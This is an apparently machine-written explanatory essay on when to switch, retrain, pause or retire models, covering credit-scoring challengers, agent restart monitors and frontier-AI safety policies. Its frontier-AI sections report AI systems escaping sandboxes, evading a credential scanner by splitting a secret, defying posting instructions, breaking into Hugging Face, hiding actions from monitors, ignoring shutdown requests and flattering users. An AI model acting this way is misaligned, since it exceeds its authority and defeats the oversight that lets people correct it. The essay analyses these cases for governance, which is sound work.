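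They also can't detect changes in the software around a model. In April 2026, Anthropic traced a further round of complaints to changes in its coding product, Claude Code, and said its API was unaffected. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the model's weights hadn't changed either. The news site LeadDev lists three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly discarded its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool uses. A check on the API would have missed all three, so a firm that relies on such a product still needs to evaluate the whole product on a schedule.

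## A credit-scoring model and its challenger: continue, switch or discard

micro1 had to track an agent whose reliability kept changing. A lender may have the opposite problem, with a well-understood model in use and a possible replacement that keeps changing. Suppose the lender has years of loan records and a model that uses them to predict which borrowers will default. A new source of data then becomes available, such as applicants' bank transactions. A model that used this data might predict better, but the old records don't contain it, so the lender can train the new model only on recent loans. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, study when the lender should change models. They call the existing model the incumbent and the new one the challenger.

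At each review, the lender has three choices:

- **Switch:** put the challenger into production.
- **Discard:** reject the challenger permanently and stop collecting the new data.
- **Continue:** collect more data and decide at a later review.

### A replacement that improves with time

So far, the replacement value has mostly been a fixed number, and the principal has been unsure only about the agent. Here the lender already knows how well the incumbent performs, so testing it again would be worth little. The lender doesn't know how good the challenger will become. A challenger trained on 500 loans may be worse than the incumbent but become clearly better after training on 50,000. Its early scores are also noisy, because the lender has few loans to test it on.

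Waiting produces a better challenger but leaves less time to use it. Digalakis and colleagues assume that the challenger's advantage per loan is

g* − g₀/N^α,

where N is the number of loans with the new data, g* is the eventual advantage, g₀ is the initial deficit and α is the learning speed. If the lender makes n loans a day and switches on day t of a planning horizon of T days, it earns the advantage for T − t days. For long horizons, the best day to train the challenger and switch is approximately

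t* ≈ (αg₀T / (g*n^α))^(1/(1+α)),

so it grows in proportion to T^(1/(1+α)).

If the challenger matches the incumbent after one day's loans, it reaches 90 percent of its eventual advantage after 10 days when α = 1 and after 100 days when α = 0.5.

| Horizon | Best day to switch, α = 1 | Best day to switch, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 days | 32 | 66 |
| 10,000 days | 100 | 298 |

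A lender with a longer horizon should wait longer, but for a smaller share of the horizon. When the horizon is already long, making it ten times longer multiplies the waiting time by about 3.2 if α is 1 and about 4.6 if α is 0.5.

Costs don't appear in the formula. If the new data cost the same per loan before and after the switch, and switching has a fixed cost, the lender pays the same total whenever it switches. These costs therefore determine only whether switching is worthwhile. (The timing does depend on costs if they change after the switch, or if retraining costs more as the data accumulate.)

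Suppose the horizon is 1,000 days and the new data cost 40 percent of g* per loan. Switching to the α = 0.5 challenger on day 66 captures 82 percent of what the full advantage would have been worth from the first day, for a net gain of 42 percent. A very slow challenger, with α = 0.1, captures at most 34 percent, which is less than the data cost, so the lender should discard it immediately even though its eventual advantage is larger than that cost.

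### How much the lender loses without foresight

The lender can't use the formula directly because it doesn't know α or g* in advance, so Digalakis and colleagues compare practical rules with an "oracle" that knows the challenger's whole future. A rule's regret is how much less it earns than the oracle on average. They prove that regret grows no faster than T^(2/3)√(log T) for any rule that decides at roughly the right time, on the order of T^(2/3), and chooses correctly between switching and discarding unless the two options are nearly equal in value.

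The power of two thirds comes from balancing two losses. The loss from waiting t days is proportional to t. The errors in training and measuring the challenger shrink roughly as 1/√t, so deciding after t days loses about T/√t over the whole horizon. The two losses are similar when t is around T^(2/3). If we ignore the logarithm, a horizon eight times as long raises the limit on total regret fourfold, so the limit on regret per day halves. The proof doesn't specify the constant in front of T^(2/3), so a lender can't use it to pick a date.

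### The LendingClub study

Digalakis and colleagues tested several rules on 705,302 loans made between May 2014 and April 2017 through LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending platform. About 21 percent of the loans defaulted. The incumbent was trained on 189,250 loans from 2014 and 2015 and used seven facts about each loan and borrower, such as income and credit score. The challenger added 22 more facts, including the number of mortgages and LendingClub's own risk grade, but could use only loans from 2016 onward.

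The first review came after 500 loans, and the batches then doubled in size until the eighth review, after 127,500 loans. At each review, the challenger was trained on half of the accumulated loans and tested on the other half. If training compute is proportional to the number of loans, all eight reviews together use about twice as much as a single review at the end. Reviewing every 500 loans would use 128 times as much as that single review.

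The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a model rates a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. Each point of AUC was worth a fixed amount per loan. The researchers ran every rule on 30 different samples of the loans, in two cases:

- **Early switch:** a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns quickly, with a high training cost. The oracle switched at around the fourth review, after 7,500 loans.
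- **Late switch:** LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and learned more slowly, with a low training cost. The oracle switched at around the sixth review, after 31,500 loans.

The one-shot rule evaluates the challenger once, at a review chosen in advance. The greedy rule calculates a range for the value of switching now. It switches if the whole range is above zero, stops if it is all below zero, and otherwise continues. The look-ahead rule fits a line to the challenger's recent results and continues as long as switching at some later review looks better than the best choice now. One version also allows for measurement error when estimating the trend, so a single bad result is less likely to end the evaluation.

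| Rule | Early switch | Late switch |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, fourth review | Good | Poor, because it acts too early |
| One-shot, first or last review | Unprofitable | Unprofitable |
| Greedy | Erratic | Erratic |
| Look-ahead, trend over three reviews | Erratic, often too late | Close to the oracle |
| Look-ahead, allowing for error | Close to the oracle | Close to the oracle |

The greedy rule sometimes discarded challengers that would have been profitable, because its estimates in the first three reviews were noisy and often negative. At the first review, the lender has only 250 test loans, of which about 52 end in default. The standard error for an AUC of 0.70 is then about 0.04, compared with 0.01 at the fourth review. Requiring more confidence before stopping makes this mistake less common but may delay stopping for too long. No single confidence setting worked well across the costs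 that Digalakis and colleagues tried.

A greedy rule can also fail when measurements are perfect. In the example with α = 0.5 and data costs of 40 percent, the challenger is exactly as good as the incumbent on the first day, so the rule would discard it that day and lose the net gain of 42 percent. A less precise measurement could prevent this, because the range might include zero and the evaluation would then continue. Using this rule is the same mistake as judging the 60-percent test by its first result, because the rule counts only what the challenger is worth now.

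The one-shot rule works when its date happens to be close to the best date, which the lender doesn't know beforehand. The three-review trend overestimated future improvement when early progress was steep. In the early-switch case, high training costs made a delay of one or two reviews expensive.

Even the best rule could lose money when margins were thin. When the cost of data rose tenfold in the early-switch case, the oracle still made a small profit. The look-ahead rule that allows for error made a loss, even though it switched less than one review later than the oracle on average. This was probably because it paid to train a challenger at every review, while the oracle paid only once.

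The rules ranked in largely the same order when the researchers changed the batch sizes, shuffled the loans or halved the data. But the researchers had removed three useful variables, including the interest rate, partly to widen the gap between the two models. They also treated each loan's outcome as known when the loan was made, although these loans run for three or five years. A real lender would learn the outcomes much more slowly, so the study is better evidence of how the rules compare than of how soon a lender could switch.

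### Restarting an AI agent

An operator faces a faster version of this decision when an AI agent seems stuck on a task. The operator can let the agent continue or restart the task with the remaining budget. Developers build monitors that predict failure and trigger a restart, and they often judge these monitors by their accuracy. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that accuracy can be misleading, because the new attempt may fail too.

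Let q be the probability that the current attempt would succeed, and p the probability that a fresh one would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor raises an alarm for a share τ of the attempts that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. Restarting after every alarm changes the success rate by

(1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p).

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that it turns into failures. If q is 0.5 and the monitor is right 90 percent of the time in both groups, the success rate changes by 0.5p − 0.05. The monitor then lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80 percent of the time.

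Jain and Vedam recorded 194 runs on 19 bugs in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. They used 130 runs of up to 30 model calls each to calculate what would have happened if every attempt still unsolved after 16 calls had started again with the remaining 14.

| Model and tasks | No restart | Restart after 16 calls | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, first 7 tasks | 82.9% | 85.1% | +2.3 |
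| DeepSeek V4 Flash, same 7 tasks | 68.6% | 26.3% | −42.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 new tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 5 harder new tasks | 4% | 0% | −4.0 |

On six of the seven tasks, DeepSeek's successful attempts took about 20 calls or more on average, so a fresh attempt with 14 calls rarely had enough to finish. Jain and Vedam estimate that even a monitor that predicted every failure would have gained nothing for DeepSeek at this point. Luna's gain on the first seven tasks came from a single failed attempt, on a bug that it usually solved within nine calls.

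They also used the records to test, for each task, whether restarting or continuing was better. None of the 103 comparisons met their standard of evidence, mostly because there were only five attempts per task and model. Under the same standard, an operator would need to see 90 failures in a row to establish that the chance of success was below 10 percent.

Jain and Vedam didn't test a working monitor, but Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did in *The Intervention Paradox*. Their monitor had an AUC of 0.94 for predicting failure. When it predicted one, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On HotPotQA, a set of multi-step questions, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64 percent to, at best, 38.5 percent. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, they raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

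The difference depends on the share of failures the intervention rescues (r) and the share of successes it ruins (d). Intervening helps only if the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was 12 percent and d was 56 percent, so the threshold was 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, so intervening was worthwhile. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before turning a monitor on. An operator could do the same for restarts by measuring how often fresh attempts succeed with the budget that would remain.

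### Retraining when the expected loss exceeds the cost

Retraining replaces a model with a newer version. Many operators retrain on a fixed schedule, or when an alarm signals that recent errors would be unlikely if nothing had changed. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, recommends retraining when the expected loss from keeping the old model exceeds the cost of replacing it. In one example, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day, so retraining pays for itself if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days.

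A statistical alarm can go off when a cost-based rule does not favor retraining, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose retraining costs $1,000, would remove the whole loss, and, if not done now, would not happen for another 20 days.

| Probability that conditions have changed | Loss per day if they have | Expected loss over 20 days | Statistical alarm | Cost-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | $5 | $100 | Retrain | Wait |
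| 15% | $500 | $1,500 | Wait | Retrain |

The first row is realistic for operators with enough data to detect very small changes. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined 590,000 card transactions in which 190 of 428 variables had clearly shifted, but the shift didn't consistently make fraud predictions worse. ADWIN, a common alarm, used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

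In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), Katz simulated a forecasting model alongside a "shadow" copy that learned continuously. The best of his new rules retrained the model when it had drifted from the copy by more than a threshold, which was tuned to minimise the combined cost of retraining and lost accuracy. This rule beat the best fixed schedule in all 72 scenarios with changing conditions and reduced the combined cost by 32 percent on average. It beat a tuned statistical alarm in 58 scenarios, but reduced the cost by only 2.5 percent on average.

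A rule that directly compared the estimated loss with the cost of retraining did worse than this alarm in 66 of the 72. A poor estimate of the loss can cancel the benefit of making that comparison. Katz had also tuned the alarm to the same costs, which made it a strong competitor. An operator who already has a statistical alarm may therefore gain most of the benefit by resetting its threshold to reflect the costs of false alarms and delays.

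Dasari's results look less favourable to triggers of any kind. Across simulated data, network traffic and LendingClub loans, fixed schedules beat two kinds of alarm when conditions changed once, suddenly or gradually, and the model didn't learn between retrainings. On the simulated data, they were 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate. But Dasari gave each schedule and alarm a fixed number of retrainings, so using them all didn't count against a schedule. Katz's simulation penalised each retraining, and under stable conditions the best schedule retrained 47 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for his best rule.

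The certainty required to trigger retraining can also be set too high. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests a system that retrains only when checks of about 25 items at a time show, with at least 99 percent certainty, that a model no longer meets its promised standard. It had the lowest average cost of nine methods when a change barely affected the model, but reacted late when the change was harmful. With the costs in the table, the operator should retrain once the probability that the model falls short reaches 10 percent, if the daily loss would be $500.

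*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds an intermediate choice, much like the lender's option to continue. If the system detects a change but the model hasn't become much worse, or there are too few labelled examples to retrain safely, it issues an alert and monitors more closely. It can retrain once it has enough examples, provided the change is still detectable.

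## Frontier models paused, restricted or withheld: how threshold rules work in practice

It is much harder to put a price on a cyberattack carried out with the help of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems) than on a bad loan, and there are few past cases from which to estimate the probability of such an attack. Many developers of frontier models have therefore published rules for restricting a model, withholding it or stopping its training when a specified test result or event, called a trigger, occurs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The rules commonly include conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and some form of oversight.

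### What the rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. For cyberattacks they are as follows:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting important flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
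| What OpenAI must do | Have safeguards in place before release, and security controls during development | Have safeguards in place during development too, and halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve |

The decision has four steps:

1. Before releasing a model that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
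2. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attempt by human experts to bring out the dangerous capability.
3. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group assesses the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or ask for better ones.
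4. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board of directors can reverse it, and one of the board's committees oversees these decisions.

So both the model and its safeguards can be tested again. The framework sets no expiry date for a result, but it calls for new tests when OpenAI plans to release a new frontier model, when an update makes a model unexpectedly more capable, or when the conditions of use change significantly, for instance because customers can now fine-tune the model. OpenAI reviews the framework itself at least once a year.

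Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets capability thresholds. Its 2025 versions add lower alert thresholds, which a model should cross before it reaches the dangerous level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped that promise and relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

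The companies wrote these rules for themselves. The European Union's AI Act adds an outside authority and a cruder threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate such models itself. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can impose fines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company intends to comply with the EU's code of practice and a similar Californian law. It overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework* but doesn't replace it.

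### Capability and the probability of harm

A capability trigger is different from the cutoff b/(b + L), which applies to the probability that a system is unsafe. Suppose a developer will tolerate a 1 percent chance that a model enables a severe attack. The chance of such an attack is the probability that the model is capable enough to enable it, multiplied by the probability that somebody then gets past the safeguards and succeeds.

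| Model | Chance that it is capable enough | Chance that safeguards then fail | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, well protected | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Less capable, poorly protected | 10% | 20% | 2% |

A trigger based on capability alone would stop the capable model and allow the other one, while a 1 percent cutoff on harm would stop the other one and allow the capable model. OpenAI's rule partly avoids this problem because a model that crosses a threshold gets a safeguards review, which it can still pass. But a model that stays below the High threshold may get no such review.

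Capability is easier to measure, because a developer can test it before release without guessing who will attack and how often. The standard for safeguards is vaguer. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no number. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the requirement "isn't much of a commitment" for this reason. Verifying a number would take many tests, though. To show with 95 percent confidence that safeguards fail in less than 1 percent of attacks, OpenAI would need about 300 independent attacks without a failure. For 1 in 10,000 it would need about 30,000, and real attackers might still try something different.

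### Why developers should act before the trigger

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 80, and test results have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. If the developer stops only at a measured score of 80, it will miss half of the models that are exactly at the threshold. How far below 80 it should stop depends on the stakes. Let b be the benefit of continuing with a model below the threshold, and L the loss from continuing with one above it. If all true scores in the region were equally likely before the test, the developer should stop at these measured scores:

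| Loss from continuing with a dangerous model | Error of 5 points | Error of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| L = b | 80 | 80 |
| L = 10b | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| L = 100b | 68.3 | 74.2 |

The safety margin is the distance between the stopping score and 80. Because of this margin, the developer would also stop some harmless models. With an error of 5 points and a stopping score of 68.3, it would stop a harmless model with a true score of 70 about 63 percent of the time. Four times as many independent tests would halve the error and the margin. At L = 100b, the developer could then continue with models that score between 68.3 and 74.2, so the extra tests are most useful when scores are likely to fall in that range.

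More tests don't remove every reason for a margin. OpenAI treats any one round of capability testing as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to get results out of the model. Averaging more tests doesn't remove this underestimate. Capability can also grow between tests, which is why Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds. If a model in training gains 2 points a month and the developer tests it every three months, the margin needs up to 6 more points.

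OpenAI has used a margin expressed in words rather than numbers. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had Critical cyber capabilities. It tightened its controls then, 25 days before it announced that Astra had reached the threshold.

### Systems already in use

The best-documented pauses and restrictions of 2025 and 2026 come from OpenAI. Their targets ranged from a product with hundreds of millions of users to a training run that nobody outside the company could use.

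| System | Status at the time | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | In public use | Restored the previous version within days |
| Long-horizon model, 2026 | In limited internal use | Paused access, then restored it with monitoring |
| Frontier training, summer 2026 | In training | Paused for two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unreleased | Delayed it, then released it with restricted cyber functions |
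| Frontier training, September 2026 | In training | Paused for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Unreleased | Held it back |

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it made ChatGPT too flattering. The company later explained that its automated tests and a trial with users had favoured the update. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the launch tests measured flattery, so repeating them could not have changed the decision to launch, but giving more weight to the testers' impression could have. OpenAI could easily reverse the update because the previous version still existed. No published threshold played a part, since flattery isn't one of the dangers that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks.

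The long-horizon model was a general-purpose system that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when employees began to use it. In one task, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted on GitHub. In another task, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while the program was running.

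Earlier models had usually given up when they met such an obstacle, and OpenAI's evaluations had missed the new behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each action may look harmless on its own.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Serious misses would have been a reason to keep the model paused, so this test could have changed the decision. But the severity judgement is debatable, because one of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because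 it timed out. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

### Training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs provided more evidence about the models' behaviour.

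These pauses applied to research and training. OpenAI's later tests suggested that its product safeguards would have prevented the break-in. The research clusters had weaker monitoring. A developer can therefore have good reason to pause a training run while keeping a similar model on sale. If the danger comes from malicious users, who have no access to a model in training, it may instead have good reason to stop selling a model while continuing to train a similar one.

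Another pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

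This evaluation led OpenAI to make repairs before it restarted training. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the repairs were enough. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this as of late October.

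### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In August, OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, wasn't enough to confirm this, because the model might have seen the answers in training and the threshold is about unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two further evaluations. On 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra did much better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold.

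OpenAI had already tightened its controls, so the confirmation changed less than one might expect. The evaluations were worth running mainly because a negative result would have allowed OpenAI to use weaker safeguards and perhaps release the model sooner.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026). Most customers got a version with restrictions on cyber tasks, while a small group of testers had access to the advanced functions. In a test of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not have been enough, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker also has to get past separate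 classifiers and account checks.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of the simulated tests, and Astra never did. This doesn't prove that Astra's true rate is zero. No attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of 3 percent. A model might also behave better in a simulation it recognises than it would elsewhere.

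Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI gave Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

In this case the new evidence changed the decision, and the existence of GPT-6 Astra made that more likely. A good alternative lowers the tolerable probability of danger, as in the cutoff formula with a replacement value. If the new model is worth 1 when safe and loses 10 when unsafe, a developer with nothing else to sell could accept up to a 9.1 percent probability that it is unsafe. If the developer has an older model worth 0.9, the limit falls to 0.9 percent. A developer with a good product already on the market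 therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety before it releases a slightly better one.

### Why resuming should take more evidence than continuing

Pausing and restarting both cost money, because engineers have to shut down work safely, rebuild the environment and test it again. Suppose that over the next ten weeks a system brings in 1 a week if it is safe and loses 9 a week if it isn't. If q is the probability that it is unsafe, the expected value of running it is 10 − 100q. With no switching costs, the developer should run the system whenever q is below 10 percent.

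Now suppose that pausing costs 2, restarting costs 3, and the decision is fixed for ten weeks. A developer whose system is running should pause only if the expected loss from continuing is greater than 2, which means above 12 percent. One whose system is paused should restart only if the expected gain is greater than 3, which means below 7 percent. Between 7 and 12 percent, a running system should keep running and a paused one should stay paused. This gap also prevents a developer from stopping and starting every time a noisy result moves its estimate slightly across 10 percent.

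Switching costs can help safety, but they also justify tolerating more risk before a pause. If pausing were free, the developer would pause at 10 percent instead of 12. Investing in cheaper ways to stop work therefore makes earlier pauses worthwhile.

The stricter standard needn't take much longer to meet. Suppose an incident has raised q to 50 percent, and the developer runs repeated trials of the situation that caused the incident. If an unsafe system would misbehave in 10 percent of these trials and a safe one in none, q falls below 12 percent after 19 clean trials and below 7 percent after 25. If the unsafe system would misbehave in only 1 percent of trials, reaching those levels takes 199 and 258 clean trials. After a repair, earlier clean results may no longer apply, so the developer should run these trials on the repaired system.

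OpenAI now puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. It requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before release. If a monitoring system detects what looks like a serious security breach by a model in training or testing, it pages the responsible teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

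Pausing by default makes sense when a pause is short and cheap. If stopping a run for a few hours costs $10,000 and ignoring a real breach costs $10 million, pausing is worth it whenever the probability of a real breach is above 0.1 percent. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covers.

Any pause rule also assumes that the system stops when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, and none complied with every kind of shutdown request. The worst, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply in 11.7 percent of its trials on one set of tasks.

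### Whether developers should promise to pause

The argument for a binding promise is that a developer may want to relax its standard after a bad test result. By then it has spent a great deal on the model, and a competitor may be close to releasing a similar one. A standard that seemed reasonable a year earlier can look too strict, much as Si and Zhou's principal becomes lenient once it has seen the scores. Outsiders can also check whether a developer has kept a clear promise more easily than whether it has followed a general intention to be careful.

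Critics already doubted OpenAI's intentions before these events. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, argued in an article by Fortune (2025) that a post by the company leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In the Astra case, OpenAI's own rule left it a lot of freedom. Its April 2025 framework called for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI paused important work and added protections in between, but it wanted to release the model and was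 also the one deciding what the safeguards had to achieve and whether they had done so.

A developer can also commit itself to the wrong action. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold before it had a model at that level, and a strict halt might have stopped the smaller training runs that helped it test new safeguards. Iqbal and Rainforth's result about fixed rules also implies that a developer may prefer not to run a test if the result could force it to stop a model that is still worth continuing.

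Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise mainly because of competition. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This argument works only if the careful developer has enough influence on its rivals. Suppose its own model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 5 percent chance, independently. If both go ahead, the probability of at least one disaster is 6.9 percent. If the careful developer pauses and the rival doesn't change course, it is 5 percent. Continuing is safer only if it reduces the rival's risk from 5 percent to less than about 3.1 percent, perhaps because the rival adopts the careful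 developer's safety methods. That is possible, but a developer that relies on this argument has a commercial interest in believing it, and should be able to explain how its own progress would reduce the rival's risk that much.

A conditional promise is easier to keep but may never take effect. If several developers each promise to pause only when they have a clear lead, none of them has to pause in a close race. OpenAI instead may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change publicly, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These requirements limit how far standards can fall in response to a single careless rival.

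Rules that bind every developer would largely remove the competitive objection. The European Commission can act against any provider that offers a model in the EU, so a careful company there doesn't have to rely on its rivals' promises. But an order to withdraw a model from the European market doesn't stop a developer from training it or using it internally elsewhere, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

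## Chat models withdrawn from use: when retirement cannot be undone

A developer can reverse a pause but not a permanent retirement, whatever it learns later. Economists use the term "option value" for the expected gain from being able to decide later, with better information.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 0.45 probability that its system is good. A good system earns 1 per period, a bad one loses 1, and replacing it yields 0. A decisive evaluation would take one period, and the operator could then use the system for three more periods if it turned out to be good.

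At 0.45, the system is below the cutoff of 0.5, so an operator who considered only current beliefs would retire it and get 0. If the operator keeps it running during the evaluation, the first period yields 2 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.10 on average. The 45 percent chance of then earning 3 adds 1.35, for a total of 1.25. Pausing the system and testing it away from real users avoids the early loss and yields 1.35.

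The ranking changes if the evaluation needs live use, for example because a fault appears only after weeks of conversation with the same person. The operator then learns nothing from a pause. If it pauses for one period and runs the live test in the next, it has only two periods left in which to benefit from the result, and the total is −0.10 + 0.45 × 2 = 0.80.

| Choice in the first period | Offline test possible | Test needs live use |
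|---|---|---|
| Retire for good | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| Keep in use | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Even the live test is worth running at any belief above 0.2. The operator can reduce the early loss by testing on fewer users. A trial on a tenth of normal traffic would yield 1.34 if it were just as informative. Using a smaller trial matters more when a bad system does more damage. If a bad system lost 10 per period, a test in full use would yield −3.70 and the small trial about 0.85.

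### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Paying customers objected, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated how much GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported the following week that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

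The first withdrawal of GPT-4o served as a live evaluation. OpenAI learned how much some users would miss the model, which it hadn't learned from GPT-5's better test results. It could act on this because GPT-4o still existed.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had improved in the areas GPT-4o's users cared about, such as warmth and help with creative ideas, that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. Business and education customers could keep using it in customised assistants until 3 April.

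The 0.1 percent is good evidence that total demand was low, but it understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with a choice. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the number of people using the model at about 100,000 a day. Usage figures also don't measure how much each of those people would lose.

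### The Keep4o movement

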